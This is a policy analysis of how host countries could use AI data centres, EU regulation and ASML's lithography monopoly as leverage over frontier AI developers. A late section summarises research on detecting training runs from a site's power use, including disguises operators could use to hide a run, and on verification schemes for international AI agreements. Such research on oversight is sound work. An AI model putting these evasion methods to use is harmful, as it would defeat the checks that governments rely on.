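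Waits for a grid connection vary considerably within Europe. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report waits of about three years in Scotland and five or more in the rest of the United Kingdom. Germany has one of Europe's most congested grids, and some developers are reportedly choosing Belgium instead. On-site generators can shorten the wait for power. Without them, the estimates given earlier, 34 months for Britain and 42 for Germany, would be longer.

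France has an advantage as a host because its government has identified sites where large data centres can connect to the grid quickly, and the country has electricity to spare. RTE, the French grid operator, recorded net exports of 89 terawatt-hours in 2024. A data centre with one gigawatt of IT power uses about 11.4 terawatt-hours a year, so those exports could in principle supply seven of them.

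Elsewhere in Europe, electricity is expensive as well as slow to obtain, though price is a smaller obstacle than delay. McNeil, citing a Commission report, writes that it can cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the United States or China.

A government with a crowded grid can decide which companies get connected and ask for something in return, as Ireland did when it required new data centres to provide their own power generation. This works on companies that need to be in Europe, but a developer looking for somewhere to train a model can go elsewhere, such as Texas.

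### The AI Act

Europe's customers give it more power over developers than its data centres do. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is based and wherever it trained the model. Even if OpenAI kept all its chips in Texas, it would have to comply to sell its models in France.

Companies must document such a model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the highest estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 94 times that. The security duty also covers a model's physical infrastructure, so in principle EU security requirements apply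 to a data centre in Tennessee.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In May 2026, EU negotiators reached a deal on a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which mainly delays the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of those rules now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. The timetable for general-purpose models stayed the same.

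The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, nearly three times what a one-year delay costs the 100-megawatt American data centre. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

A developer cannot avoid these penalties by moving its chips to another country. It would have to stop selling to Europeans, and the EU accounts for roughly a sixth of the world economy. But it can avoid rules on European data centres by serving its European customers from elsewhere.

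Withdrawing a model from the European market would also hurt European companies, which may rely on it. Washington might retaliate, since President Trump has repeatedly attacked the EU's technology rules. The Commission can more easily demand documents or impose a fine than ban a leading American model.

### ASML

The Netherlands has a different kind of power because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC needs these machines to make the most advanced AI chips. Liu and Turobov find that most European countries hold several positions in only a few layers of the AI supply chain, but even one such position can be very valuable, as ASML's is.

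A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the importance of Europe's supply of new EUV machines. Suppose companies have sold 66 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and that without new EUV machines chip production stays at the 2026 level of 46 million a year. The total would reach 112 million by the end of 2027, compared with 218 million if it grew 3.3-fold. After one year, world compute would be almost seven months behind that growth path. At the same growth rate, closing all the AI data centres in the EU, which have at most 5% of world compute, would set it back by about 16 days.

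The real effect in the first year would be smaller, because chipmakers would still be installing machines they had already received, and better chip designs would get more computing from the same factories. But ASML's engineers also maintain the machines, so a ban on maintenance would have an effect sooner than a ban on sales.

The Dutch government has used its control over ASML's exports mainly against China, often after American pressure. In 2019 it withheld a licence for an EUV machine that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had ordered. After an agreement with the United States and Japan in 2023, it began requiring licences for some of ASML's less advanced machines. The United States then claimed direct authority over two further models because they contained American parts. In September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring its own licences for those models, which formally restored Dutch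 control but left the policy close to the American one.

This cooperation was expensive for ASML, which made more than a third of its sales in China in 2024. It also shows how hard it would be for the Netherlands to act against American interests. ASML makes part of the EUV light source in San Diego, so the United States could respond to a Dutch embargo by withholding parts. Germany would also have influence over an embargo, because the machines depend on mirrors from the German company Zeiss.

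A Dutch embargo would also be a crude way to influence a developer. ASML sells to chipmakers, so stopping deliveries to TSMC would hurt Mistral and every European buyer of chips as well as OpenAI. The threat is more useful for deterring Washington from trying to cut Europe off from AI chips altogether, since the Netherlands could do serious damage in return.

### What has changed developers' conduct

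Data protection authorities have the clearest record of changing what developers do. In March 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. ChatGPT returned with age checks, clearer privacy notices and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. In August 2024, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission took it to court, X agreed to stop training its Grok models on posts it had collected from European users that spring and summer.

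The Irish case affected training, but only the data used in it. Ireland had authority because X has its European head office in Dublin and users throughout the EU, not because of the many data centres around the city.

The AI Act's effect is harder to judge. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories to that chapter promise to assess serious risks before releasing a model and report on them to the Commission's AI Office. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had similar policies, and California passed its own law on frontier AI safety two months later. The refusals show that companies felt free to reject the code, though the act binds them either way.

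Delayed releases are ambiguous evidence of European leverage. Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot in June 2023 after questions from the Irish regulator, and released it a month later with more privacy controls. Meta excluded people and companies based in the EU from its licences for Llama models that process images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. European developers lost access, but Meta did not change how it made the models. A company can use such exclusions to put pressure on the regulator.

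The authorities won these concessions, which did not depend on a European data centre, because developers wanted European users. The authorities gained the most on privacy and the least on the pace or direction of frontier research.

### Reasons to build anyway

Europe may still want data centres to secure its access to AI. According to the Commission report that McNeil cites, the EU's five largest cloud providers are all American, and this dependence carries "risks to service continuity". Leicht gives three reasons to run particular AI systems at home: they process sensitive data, they must not be interrupted, or they must respond very quickly, as in some factories.

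Domestic machines would provide only partial protection, because even a country that can run all its own AI still has to import new chips and usually new models. Leicht therefore expects a small gain in sovereignty for a potentially high cost. But installed chips would keep working for some years, so a hospital or ministry could run a Mistral model on them during a dispute with Washington. Governments could protect such vital services with far less capacity than the whole economy uses.

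Tax revenue is a weaker reason to build gigafactories, since some of their income will be public money. Their contracts limit the risk to taxpayers, because the consortium pays for construction and public bodies pay for computing time. The remaining risk is that governments will not need all the computing they have promised to buy. Open Future points out that the programme assumes European companies and researchers will want very large sites, and steers them towards such sites.

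### Other uses for the money

Phillips-Robins and colleagues oppose subsidising data centres and want governments to remove delays instead. Because computing equipment costs much the same everywhere, a subsidy has to be very large to change where a company builds. The EU's €10 billion ($11.4 billion) is less than 2% of the $670 billion that the largest American technology companies were due to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

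Faster approvals could be worth nearly as much as a large subsidy. If a year's delay costs as much in Europe as in the United States, $543 million per 100 megawatts, opening the seven gigafactories a year earlier would be worth more than $5 billion to their owners, almost half the planned public funding. Reinforcing a grid is expensive, but the new lines would also serve homes, factories and power plants.

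The Commission could gain influence over frontier AI by spending more on enforcing the law it already has. One per cent of the planned €10 billion would pay a hundred more specialists €100,000 a year for ten years. The AI Office needs people who can judge whether a developer's safety tests are adequate, and it competes for them with companies that pay much more.

Data centres could support that effort by giving European companies somewhere to run a replacement if the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw its model. Developers would take the threat of such an order more seriously if Europe had both another model and enough chips to run it. But European users would need to be able to rely on those chips in a dispute, and a gigafactory that had leased most of its chips to an American hyperscaler might have few to spare.

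## Can planned capacity give a country leverage before it is built?

A government may be able to bargain with the promise of a data centre, though it cannot switch the site off until it is built. Most of the capacity that Gulf and European governments talk about has not been built yet. The promise gives more leverage if the finished site will hold a large share of the world's compute, which depends on how much everyone else builds in the meantime.

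### Shares of a growing total

On Epoch AI's figures, about 20 million H100-equivalents were probably running worldwide by late May 2026. If the running total grows 3.3 times a year, the higher of Epoch AI's two growth rates, then at the start of January 2028, 1.61 years later, it will be:

20 million × 3.3^1.61 ≈ 137 million

At the lower rate, 2.5 times a year, it will be about 87 million.

Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, to have 1.5 to 2.3% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2028. Its first 200 megawatts would be about 0.7% of the capacity running today. The site's capacity is expected to grow eightfold in thirteen months, while its share of the world total only doubles or triples. Losing the whole site in 2028 would set back the growth of world computing capacity by five to nine days, compared with two or three days for losing the first phase now.

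Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents, as much as Abu Dhabi should have in 2028. Epoch AI has also found that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since 2024. If that continues, the largest site in January 2028 will have about 5.3 million H100-equivalents, and Abu Dhabi would have less than two-fifths of that. Abu Dhabi's relative position would still improve, since its first phase has about a sixth of the capacity that Colossus 2 in Tennessee has now.

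Keeping the same share is even harder in agentic inference, which means running models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A site with old chips therefore falls behind faster in agentic inference than in computing capacity measured in H100-equivalents.

The full Abu Dhabi campus, at 5 gigawatts, is harder to compare with the rest of the world because it would not be complete until about 2031. Extending the two growth rates that far gives a world total of between 3 and 15 billion H100-equivalents, which looks implausible when spending on AI infrastructure is already close to 1% of world output. Gigawatts are a better unit over such a long period. Europe 2031 expects AI data centres worldwide to reach 300 gigawatts by 2030 and 373 gigawatts in 2031, so the campus would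 be:

5 ÷ 373 ≈ 1.3% of the world total

On these figures, the UAE could build the other 4 gigawatts and still have no larger a share in 2031 than in 2028. The comparison is rough, since one share is measured in chips and the other in power, but it shows that a fixed target is a poor guide to future influence.

The campus would also need about 44 terawatt-hours of electricity a year if it ran continuously at 5 gigawatts, or 57 if cooling needs extra power. Zanon compares the campus's needs to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. The country's Barakah nuclear plant supplies roughly that share, and its four reactors took twelve years to build. The UAE can build gas and solar plants faster, but to keep its promise of 5 gigawatts of computing, it would have to build or divert that much generating capacity.

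### Europe's 15% target

Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, has a much more ambitious target. He wants Europe to have 15% of the world's compute by 2030, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). The Commission has promised only to review the idea. Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026) reports that a group including the Nobel-winning economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager proposed the same target in September.

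Europe's share today is about 5%, so the target sounds like a tripling. But the world total is growing too. Fifteen per cent of 300 gigawatts is 45 gigawatts, and Europe 2031 expects Europe to have 2.3 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Its capacity would have to grow almost twentyfold in four years, or slightly more than double every year. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the cost would be:

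(45 − 2.3) × $38 billion ≈ $1.6 trillion

The seven gigafactories would account for about 1 gigawatt of the 45-gigawatt target. If the target refers to IT power, data centres meeting it would use more than 500 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, nearly a fifth of what the EU now generates.

Europe 2031 projects that, without a change of policy, Europe's share would rise briefly to 8% in 2028 and then fall to slightly below 5% in 2031, even though its capacity would reach 17.5 gigawatts. France would have 24% of that capacity and Norway 11%.

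| Host | Date | Capacity | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi, first phase | December 2026 | 0.25 million H100-equivalents | About 0.7% |
| Abu Dhabi, one gigawatt | January 2028 | 2.0 million H100-equivalents | 1.5 to 2.3% |
| Abu Dhabi, full campus | 2031 | 5 GW | 1.3% |
| France, on current policy | 2031 | 4.2 GW | 1.1% |
| Europe, on current policy | 2031 | 17.5 GW | 4.7% |
| Europe, at the envoy's target | 2030 | 45 GW | 15% |

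These shares depend heavily on the forecast. Europe 2031 takes its figure for the world's total compute from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, but does not use the group's national shares. The group expects the United States to have 84% of the world's compute by the end of the decade and China to have nearly all of the rest, leaving almost nothing for Europe or the Gulf.

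A 15% share would matter more in 2031 than now if growth slows. In the Europe 2031 forecast, world capacity grows by only 24% between 2030 and 2031. Assuming chips also do 30% more computing per watt each year, compute would take about 17 months to double. The world would need four months to replace a 15% loss, compared with two months if compute doubled every nine months. The slowdown is uncertain because the project got its 2031 figure by fitting a curve that levels off.

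Europe would also need the chips. Europe 2031 assumes factories are already making as many as they can, so any chips Europe gets would otherwise have gone elsewhere, mostly to the United States. Under its plan, Europe would use its position in the chip supply chain to get them. Aghion, Vestager and their colleagues likewise want European countries to use ASML's machines as leverage. In both plans, Europe needs leverage from another source before it can become a large host.

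### Announced and delivered capacity

Few governments have a record of delivering capacity on this scale, so a developer has to judge which plans will result in working machines. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* adds up the AI clusters in Epoch AI's database, including planned ones. Its 2030 figures cover the United States, the European Union and the rest of the world, but exclude China. The table below converts them to H100-equivalents and also excludes China from the 2025 shares.

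| Group | Working in July 2025 | Working or planned by end of 2030 | Share in 2025 | Share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.4 million | 41 million | 83% | 54% |
| European Union | 0.09 million | 2.6 million | 5% | 3% |
| Rest of the world | 0.2 million | 33 million | 12% | 43% |

Under the plans, countries outside the United States, the EU and China would nearly quadruple their share, but most of that increase probably comes from one project. The rest-of-the-world column rises by 22 million H100-equivalents in 2030 alone, and Epoch AI's database lists the full Abu Dhabi campus at 20 million, to be completed that year. Without the campus, the group's share in 2030 would be 22% instead of 43%.

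The total is also too low to be a forecast. The three columns add up to 77 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than the 87 to 137 million that could be running at the start of 2028. The database covers only 10 to 20% of existing capacity, and it probably over-represents projects announced early. A government that wants to attract investors has good reason to publicise a site five years ahead, while a company extending its Texas campus may say nothing until it applies for a permit. De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), who published the figures in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, warn readers not to treat them as a forecast.

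Past announcements have a mixed record. Khazna, G42's data centre subsidiary, finished the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus roughly when Epoch AI expected. But its 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate, is more than a year late, and MEED reported on 9 December that the company was still preparing to hand it over. Nineteen months after the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus, the finished buildings have room for 4% of the planned capacity.

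Saudi Arabia has a larger gap between announcements and construction. In late 2024 Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported that Amazon had committed $5.3 billion to data centres there and that a partnership with Google was to be the start of a $100 billion AI hub. Two years later, companies had at most 486 megawatts under construction in the country in total. That capacity would cost about $18 billion by Epoch AI's figure for the cost of a gigawatt, even if every building is for AI. Sites that have already opened may account for some of the difference.

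A late site loses much of its value as a bargaining tool. If Stargate UAE reached one gigawatt in January 2029 instead of 2028, with the same chips, its share of world compute would be 0.4 to 0.9% rather than 1.5 to 2.3%. Newer chips would offset part of the loss. ORF America's *Behind the Billions* argues that countries will gain an advantage by quickly turning commitments into reliable working capacity, and this arithmetic supports that view.

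### Bargaining before and after construction

The balance between a host and a developer changes as a site goes from plan to working data centre.

| Stage | What leaving costs the developer | What the host can do |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Almost nothing | Offer land, power and fast permits |
| Construction | Money already spent, and months of delay | Hold up permits or the grid connection |
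| New chips running | Working capacity that is hard to replace | Tax, regulate or close the site |
| Chips ageing | Less each year | The same, but it needs new investment and export licences |

A developer that can still choose another country gets good terms. Once the site is running, the host can try to renegotiate those terms, as Vernon's theory predicts, until the chips need replacing.

Companies know this before they invest. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE was worth about $350 million more than one in the United States before the war with Iran. The land, building and utility works for a site of that size cost roughly $1.2 billion. Suppose a company pays for these itself and sees some chance that the government will later make them unusable. The UAE's whole advantage disappears if that chance is:

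$350 million ÷ $1.2 billion ≈ 29%

A smaller chance would still make the company ask for something in return, such as lower taxes or a guarantee. Governments have long given guarantees to investors in mines, pipelines and power plants, by promising that future laws will not apply to the project or by agreeing to settle disputes before arbitrators in another country. The company can also buy insurance against expropriation or build in stages, so that it never has too much money at risk.

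Guarantees strong enough to reassure a company also make it harder for the host government to demand changes later, but if the guarantees are weak, the company may build elsewhere. A government that wants leverage could instead ask for its conditions at the start, such as a reserved share of the computing capacity or a right to inspect safety tests. It would have to offer enough to make the site worthwhile despite those conditions, but it wouldn't have to break a promise to get what it wants.

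In Abu Dhabi, OpenAI probably has little equipment of its own to lose, because G42 has taken most of the financial risk. This is a convincing guarantee, but it reverses the bargaining roles in Vernon's theory. Once the site is finished, G42 needs a tenant, and OpenAI could be the one to ask for better terms. A lease that obliged OpenAI to pay for many years even if it left would give G42 back some bargaining power, but the companies have not published their contract.

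Planned capacity can also give a developer, or the US government, leverage over the host. The larger the expansion a host hopes for, the more it has to lose from a dispute. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to need eight more 100-megawatt buildings after the first two. If the Emirati government closed the first phase to win a concession, it would risk losing the tenant and the chips for the next 800 megawatts.

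### When a promise has force

The UAE's unbuilt data centre site has already helped it secure the May 2025 framework for importing Nvidia chips, although the country's money mattered at least as much as its land.

A promise of capacity would give a country more leverage over a developer that could not get enough power in the United States. At the rate Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate, delaying a gigawatt of American capacity by a year costs about $5.4 billion. If the only alternative to Abu Dhabi were a year's wait for power in Texas, the UAE could in principle ask for money or conditions worth up to that much. If the developer were short of chips rather than power, the UAE could ask for almost nothing, because the developer would have no chips to put in the building.

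Competition between hosts limits what each can demand. If India could have a site ready only three months after the UAE, the most the UAE could ask would be the cost of a three-month delay. The model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues puts that cost at $178 million per 100 megawatts, or about $1.8 billion per gigawatt, though the cost does not rise in proportion to the length of the delay. Europe 2031 counts more than 23 gigawatts of very large planned projects in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Many of these will be late or never open, so a host that already has a substation and finished buildings is in a much better bargaining position than the list suggests.

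A promise of capacity also gives a country more leverage as a developer comes to rely on it. By the last months of construction, the developer may have promised the capacity to customers, and the owner of the chips may have taken delivery. The servers for one gigawatt cost about $26 billion. If they last five years, each month that they wait for power wastes more than $400 million. A government that delays a grid connection at that point does a lot of damage but loses little itself in the short term, provided that someone else owns the chips. In Abu Dhabi, G42 would probably bear most of the loss.

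OpenAI would notice a delay in Abu Dhabi but could cope with it, since the full gigawatt would be only about 8% of the capacity it seems to expect in 2027. A smaller developer that had planned to train its next model there would be easier to pressure.

### Power and local opposition in the United States

The argument that host countries gain leverage has long relied on the United States running short of power. In late 2024 Transformer reported a forecast that AI data centres worldwide would need another 130 gigawatts by 2030, while total American power generation would grow by only 30 gigawatts. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the forecast for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thought the United States could build only a few 5-gigawatt data centres by then. Gulf states, by contrast, had a record of building power plants quickly.

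The comparison was uneven because it set worldwide demand against American supply. Since then, the US share of new compute has risen, partly because companies installed their own gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. Abigael (2026), in *UAE could move ahead in AI race*, reports that speakers at a Dubai conference in December still argued that electricity shortages elsewhere could help the UAE. The speakers may be right about the late 2020s, but so far the shortage has not driven much frontier compute abroad.

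Local opposition is a newer obstacle. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that researchers affiliated with the University of Virginia had found more than 300 local moratoriums in force across 45 states by early November. Of the moratoriums the researchers reviewed, local governments passed 73 in June, 66 in July, 57 in August and 28 in September. They most often last a year.

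Voters seem to want tighter controls on data centres. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, reports that 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided by 4 November favoured them. A week later the city of Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to the end of June 2027. Memphis, home to the Colossus data centres, has temporarily paused new ones and is working on permanent rules.

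Companies are also dropping projects. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) estimates that $64 billion of planned investment was halted in the third quarter of 2026. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, that would pay for about 1.7 gigawatts of AI data centres, more than all of Stargate UAE.

Yet the moratoriums have stopped little construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that they are holding up 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, equal to about 6% of the 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027. A company that meets opposition in one place can also usually try another, since the US has more than 3,000 counties and many more cities and towns, and only about 300 places have bans.

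That count probably understates the later effect. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes governments restricting data centres before any company proposes one, and a list of delayed projects leaves out those that were never proposed. An American data centre takes about two years from approval to running chips, so companies that failed to get permits in the summer of 2026 would have less capacity mainly from the second half of 2028. By then Abu Dhabi should have its full gigawatt. But many of the moratoriums will expire in 2027 unless local governments extend them.

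The federal government wants faster construction but has limited power over where it happens. On 3 December President Trump signed a law that speeds up federal permits for infrastructure. Hunter explains that the law will help power plants more than data centres, which rarely need a federal permit. State and local governments will still decide on most sites.

Even a modest American shortfall could matter to one host. If companies moved abroad the 2.3 gigawatts now on hold in the United States, they could fill a site the size of Stargate UAE twice over. But they are more likely to move most of it to another American county, where they would need no export licence and face no risk from Iranian missiles.

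Statewide bans would be harder to avoid. New York has paused new hyperscale data centres, but *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found in August that governors and lawmakers in other states were hesitant to follow. A similar ban in Texas would give foreign hosts much more leverage, because OpenAI has its largest site there and many developers would otherwise build there.

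## Could several host countries use their leverage together?

A developer that dislikes one host's terms can usually build somewhere else. If every country with a suitable site asked for the same terms, the developer could not go elsewhere, so a group of hosts could demand things that no member could get alone. But each member can attract more data centres by offering easier terms than the rest of the group.

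### Three hosts and one developer

Suppose a developer wants three 100-megawatt sites. Countries A, B and C could each power all three sites immediately, but in the United States the developer would have to wait a year. That wait costs $543 million per site, according to an estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The other numbers in this example are invented. A host earns $100 million from each site, and all three hosts want safety inspections that would cost the developer $300 million per site.

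If only country A insists on inspections, the developer builds in countries B and C. If A and B both insist, it builds everything in C. If all three insist, it has to choose between inspections and a year's delay, and it accepts the inspections because they cost less. The first two countries to join therefore gain nothing until the third does.

Now suppose that each country thinks having all three sites inspected is worth $80 million to it.

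| | Gain to A | Gain to B | Gain to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three insist, one site each | $180 million | $180 million | $180 million |
| C drops the inspections and gets every site | 0 | 0 | $300 million |
| All three drop them, one site each | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |

A, B and C face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by dropping the inspections, whatever the other two do. But if each follows its own interest, all three drop the inspections and end up $80 million worse off than if they had all kept them.

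The agreement is more likely to hold if the developer comes back every year for three more sites. C gains $120 million in the first year by cheating, but if A and B then abandon inspections permanently, C loses $80 million in each later year and is worse off overall by the third year. The other hosts have to notice the cheating first, though, which is hard when contracts are secret. A host could also keep the inspections but quietly compensate the developer with cheap electricity.

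The option of using a site in the United States limits what even a united group of host countries can demand. If the developer could get an American site by waiting three months, and the delay would cost it $178 million, it would refuse a demand that would cost it $300 million.

Hosts gain less from acting together when they threaten to close sites that are already running. If world compute doubles every seven months, a host that closes 5% of it sets the total back by 16 days. Three such hosts together set it back by 50 days, barely more than three times as long. Even closing all the compute outside the United States and China, about 18% of the total, would cause a delay of only two to two and a half months. A joint closure would at least stop a developer from moving its work from one member to another.

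### Rivalry and cooperation so far

The Gulf states have mostly not used their leverage together. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, an analysis of their AI strategies, describes the UAE and Saudi Arabia as building parallel infrastructure in competition, even though they have at times coordinated through OPEC. They don't pool their computing capacity or buy chips together, which weakens both in negotiations with technology companies.

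The UAE and Saudi Arabia have also struck different bargains with the United States. The Emirati firm G42 gave up its partnerships with Huawei and other Chinese firms, while Saudi Arabia kept Huawei in its 5G network. If the two countries confronted Washington together, the UAE would risk losing its licence-free chip imports, and Saudi Arabia might spoil its chances of getting the same privilege.

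Other countries are ready to take the Gulf's customers. Atalan reports in *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* that Indian companies received enquiries for up to 500 megawatts of capacity within a couple of weeks of Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres. India also offers a twenty-year tax holiday to foreign operators that serve global customers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the tax holiday could save a 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars, about as much as a year's delay costs.

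Atalan wants the Gulf states to host backups for one another, so that services could move to Saudi Arabia or Qatar if an attack disabled sites in the UAE. This would make the region more reliable, but it would also make it easier for customers to leave any one Gulf state. That would weaken the threats each state could make alone and strengthen only a joint threat.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for cooperation, a loose coalition of democracies. Members would speed up reviews of each other's investments and adopt common rules on transparency and outside testing of AI models. They might also agree on taxes to avoid undercutting one another. The group would have a lot to offer, since the United States, its major allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone.

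But the United States would lead this coalition, and one of its purposes is to keep allies from forming rival blocs. It could help hosts get better terms from developers, but not from the US government. It would also leave out the Gulf monarchies, so a developer that disliked the coalition's testing rules could still use data centres in Abu Dhabi.

In February 2025, Harithas suggested that countries in the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule might form a bloc. They would follow a "Third Way", building AI systems good enough to give them some independence, probably with open-source models. The rule's identical limits gave these countries a shared grievance, but the US has since dropped the rule. The UAE now has easier access to chips than Malaysia, so the two have less reason to act together.

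Countries that offer different things may find it easier to cooperate. Liu (2026) argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that middle powers can gain influence through small partnerships built on complementary strengths. A country with spare electricity and a country that makes chip equipment don't compete for the same data centre, so neither gains when the other loses a customer.

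A group can also share the cost of American retaliation. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened tariffs on any that refused to revoke the tax. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, argues that Washington would find it much harder to block a tax that several countries adopted together. The EU passed its AI Act despite American opposition, which lends this argument some support.

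### What a host can see

Hosts that wanted to limit frontier training, or make it safer, would need to know what the chips on their territory were doing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms: large data centres are hard to hide, governments can deny people access to chips, computing power is easy to measure, and few companies make the most advanced chips.

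A host can learn the size of a site fairly easily, but not what the site is for.

| Information | Where a host could get it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Customs records, permits, inspections | The most computing the site could do |
| Electricity use | The grid operator, or a meter at the site | How hard the chips are working, and perhaps whether they are training a model |
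| Customers, chips rented and hours used | The compute provider's billing records | Who could have done a large training run |
| Traffic between chips | The provider's monitoring systems | Whether many chips are working on one job |
| Code and data | The developer | What the work is for |

The number of chips at a site limits how much computation it can do in a given time. Training most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, which the first phase in Abu Dhabi could do in about 11 days. The number of chips alone therefore can't rule out a frontier training run at a site this large. At a site a hundred times smaller, 10^26 operations would take about three years.

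Compute providers, the companies that make chips available to developers, hold most of the remaining information. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues propose that governments use these companies as intermediaries, much as they require banks to check customers and report suspicious payments. Providers already record who rents their chips and for how long, and they can cut off a customer that breaks the rules, but they normally can't see a customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues also warn that a provider with close ties to a developer has a reason to help it file false reports. This would be a concern in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI is due to help operate the site it uses.

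A power meter would depend less on the company's honesty. During ordinary training, chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, which uses less power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could pick up this rhythm. The rhythm drifts as hardware slows down or heats up, so they used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a signal as its frequency changes. The meter has to take at least two readings a second.

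In simulations with an operator who wasn't hiding anything, the method detected training in at least 96% of five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1%. That would mean about three false alarms a day at every site, so the researchers combined many samples before raising an alarm. They also tested eight ways of hiding a run. The most effective was varying the amount of work in each step, but the method still detected 87% of those runs within a day. In a small real experiment, this disguise made training need 93% more compute.

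Nobody has yet tried the method at a real data centre. It also detects only the rhythm of the work, not its purpose, and some ordinary work, such as running a model on a large batch of documents, can have a similar rhythm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Reinforcement learning may be harder to spot, because much of it consists of running the model.

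A host could also check a company's account of its work against a record of the data centre's traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a coded, time-stamped trace of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the trace.

A site's design also affects how easily it can be inspected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends data centres that do only AI work and are not part of sensitive military facilities, where governments would worry about inspectors learning secrets. The UAE's idea of putting data centres with military data inside mountains would make inspection harder.

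### Forcing terms on the United States

A group of host countries could try to make an unwilling United States limit AI development. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes doing this through a binding agreement. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The agreement would start once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and stop buying AI services from them. If a country kept doing dangerous research, members would impose sanctions and eventually complete economic isolation. They would all impose each penalty at the same time, so that no single country took all the retaliation.

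Hosting plays little part in this plan. The membership threshold is based on economic output and population, not chips, and most of the pressure comes from trade. Giving hosting a small role seems realistic, since even closing every data centre outside the United States and China would cause a delay of only a few months.

The members would also need other AI systems if American companies stopped serving them. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both train general-purpose models, but the estimated training compute of both is below the frontier, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

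Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that the US government would not let other countries dictate its AI policy, because the issue is too strategically important and resisting foreign pressure would be popular at home. Malaysia changed its own rules and still ended up on the American list, which supports this view. The plan also concedes that if a superpower thought it was close to superintelligence, it might accept complete isolation to get there first.

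### Enforcing an agreement that the United States has joined

Hosts would need much less leverage to enforce limits that Washington had already accepted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty of this kind, to be led by the United States and China. Each could verify the other's compliance, and other states with "specific leverage over AI development" might join the council that runs the treaty.

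Under such a treaty, American law would presumably require American companies to obey the limits abroad. The host would help enforce them, without having to threaten anyone, by letting inspectors in, sharing electricity records and cutting the power to sites that broke the rules. It would still lose some rent, but Washington would want it to act and so wouldn't cut off its supply of chips in response.

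Small hosts would matter because a banned training run may need only a small share of the world's compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would limit the size of training runs. The table shows how long a run at each limit would take at two sites, assuming the chips average 40% of their 16-bit speed.

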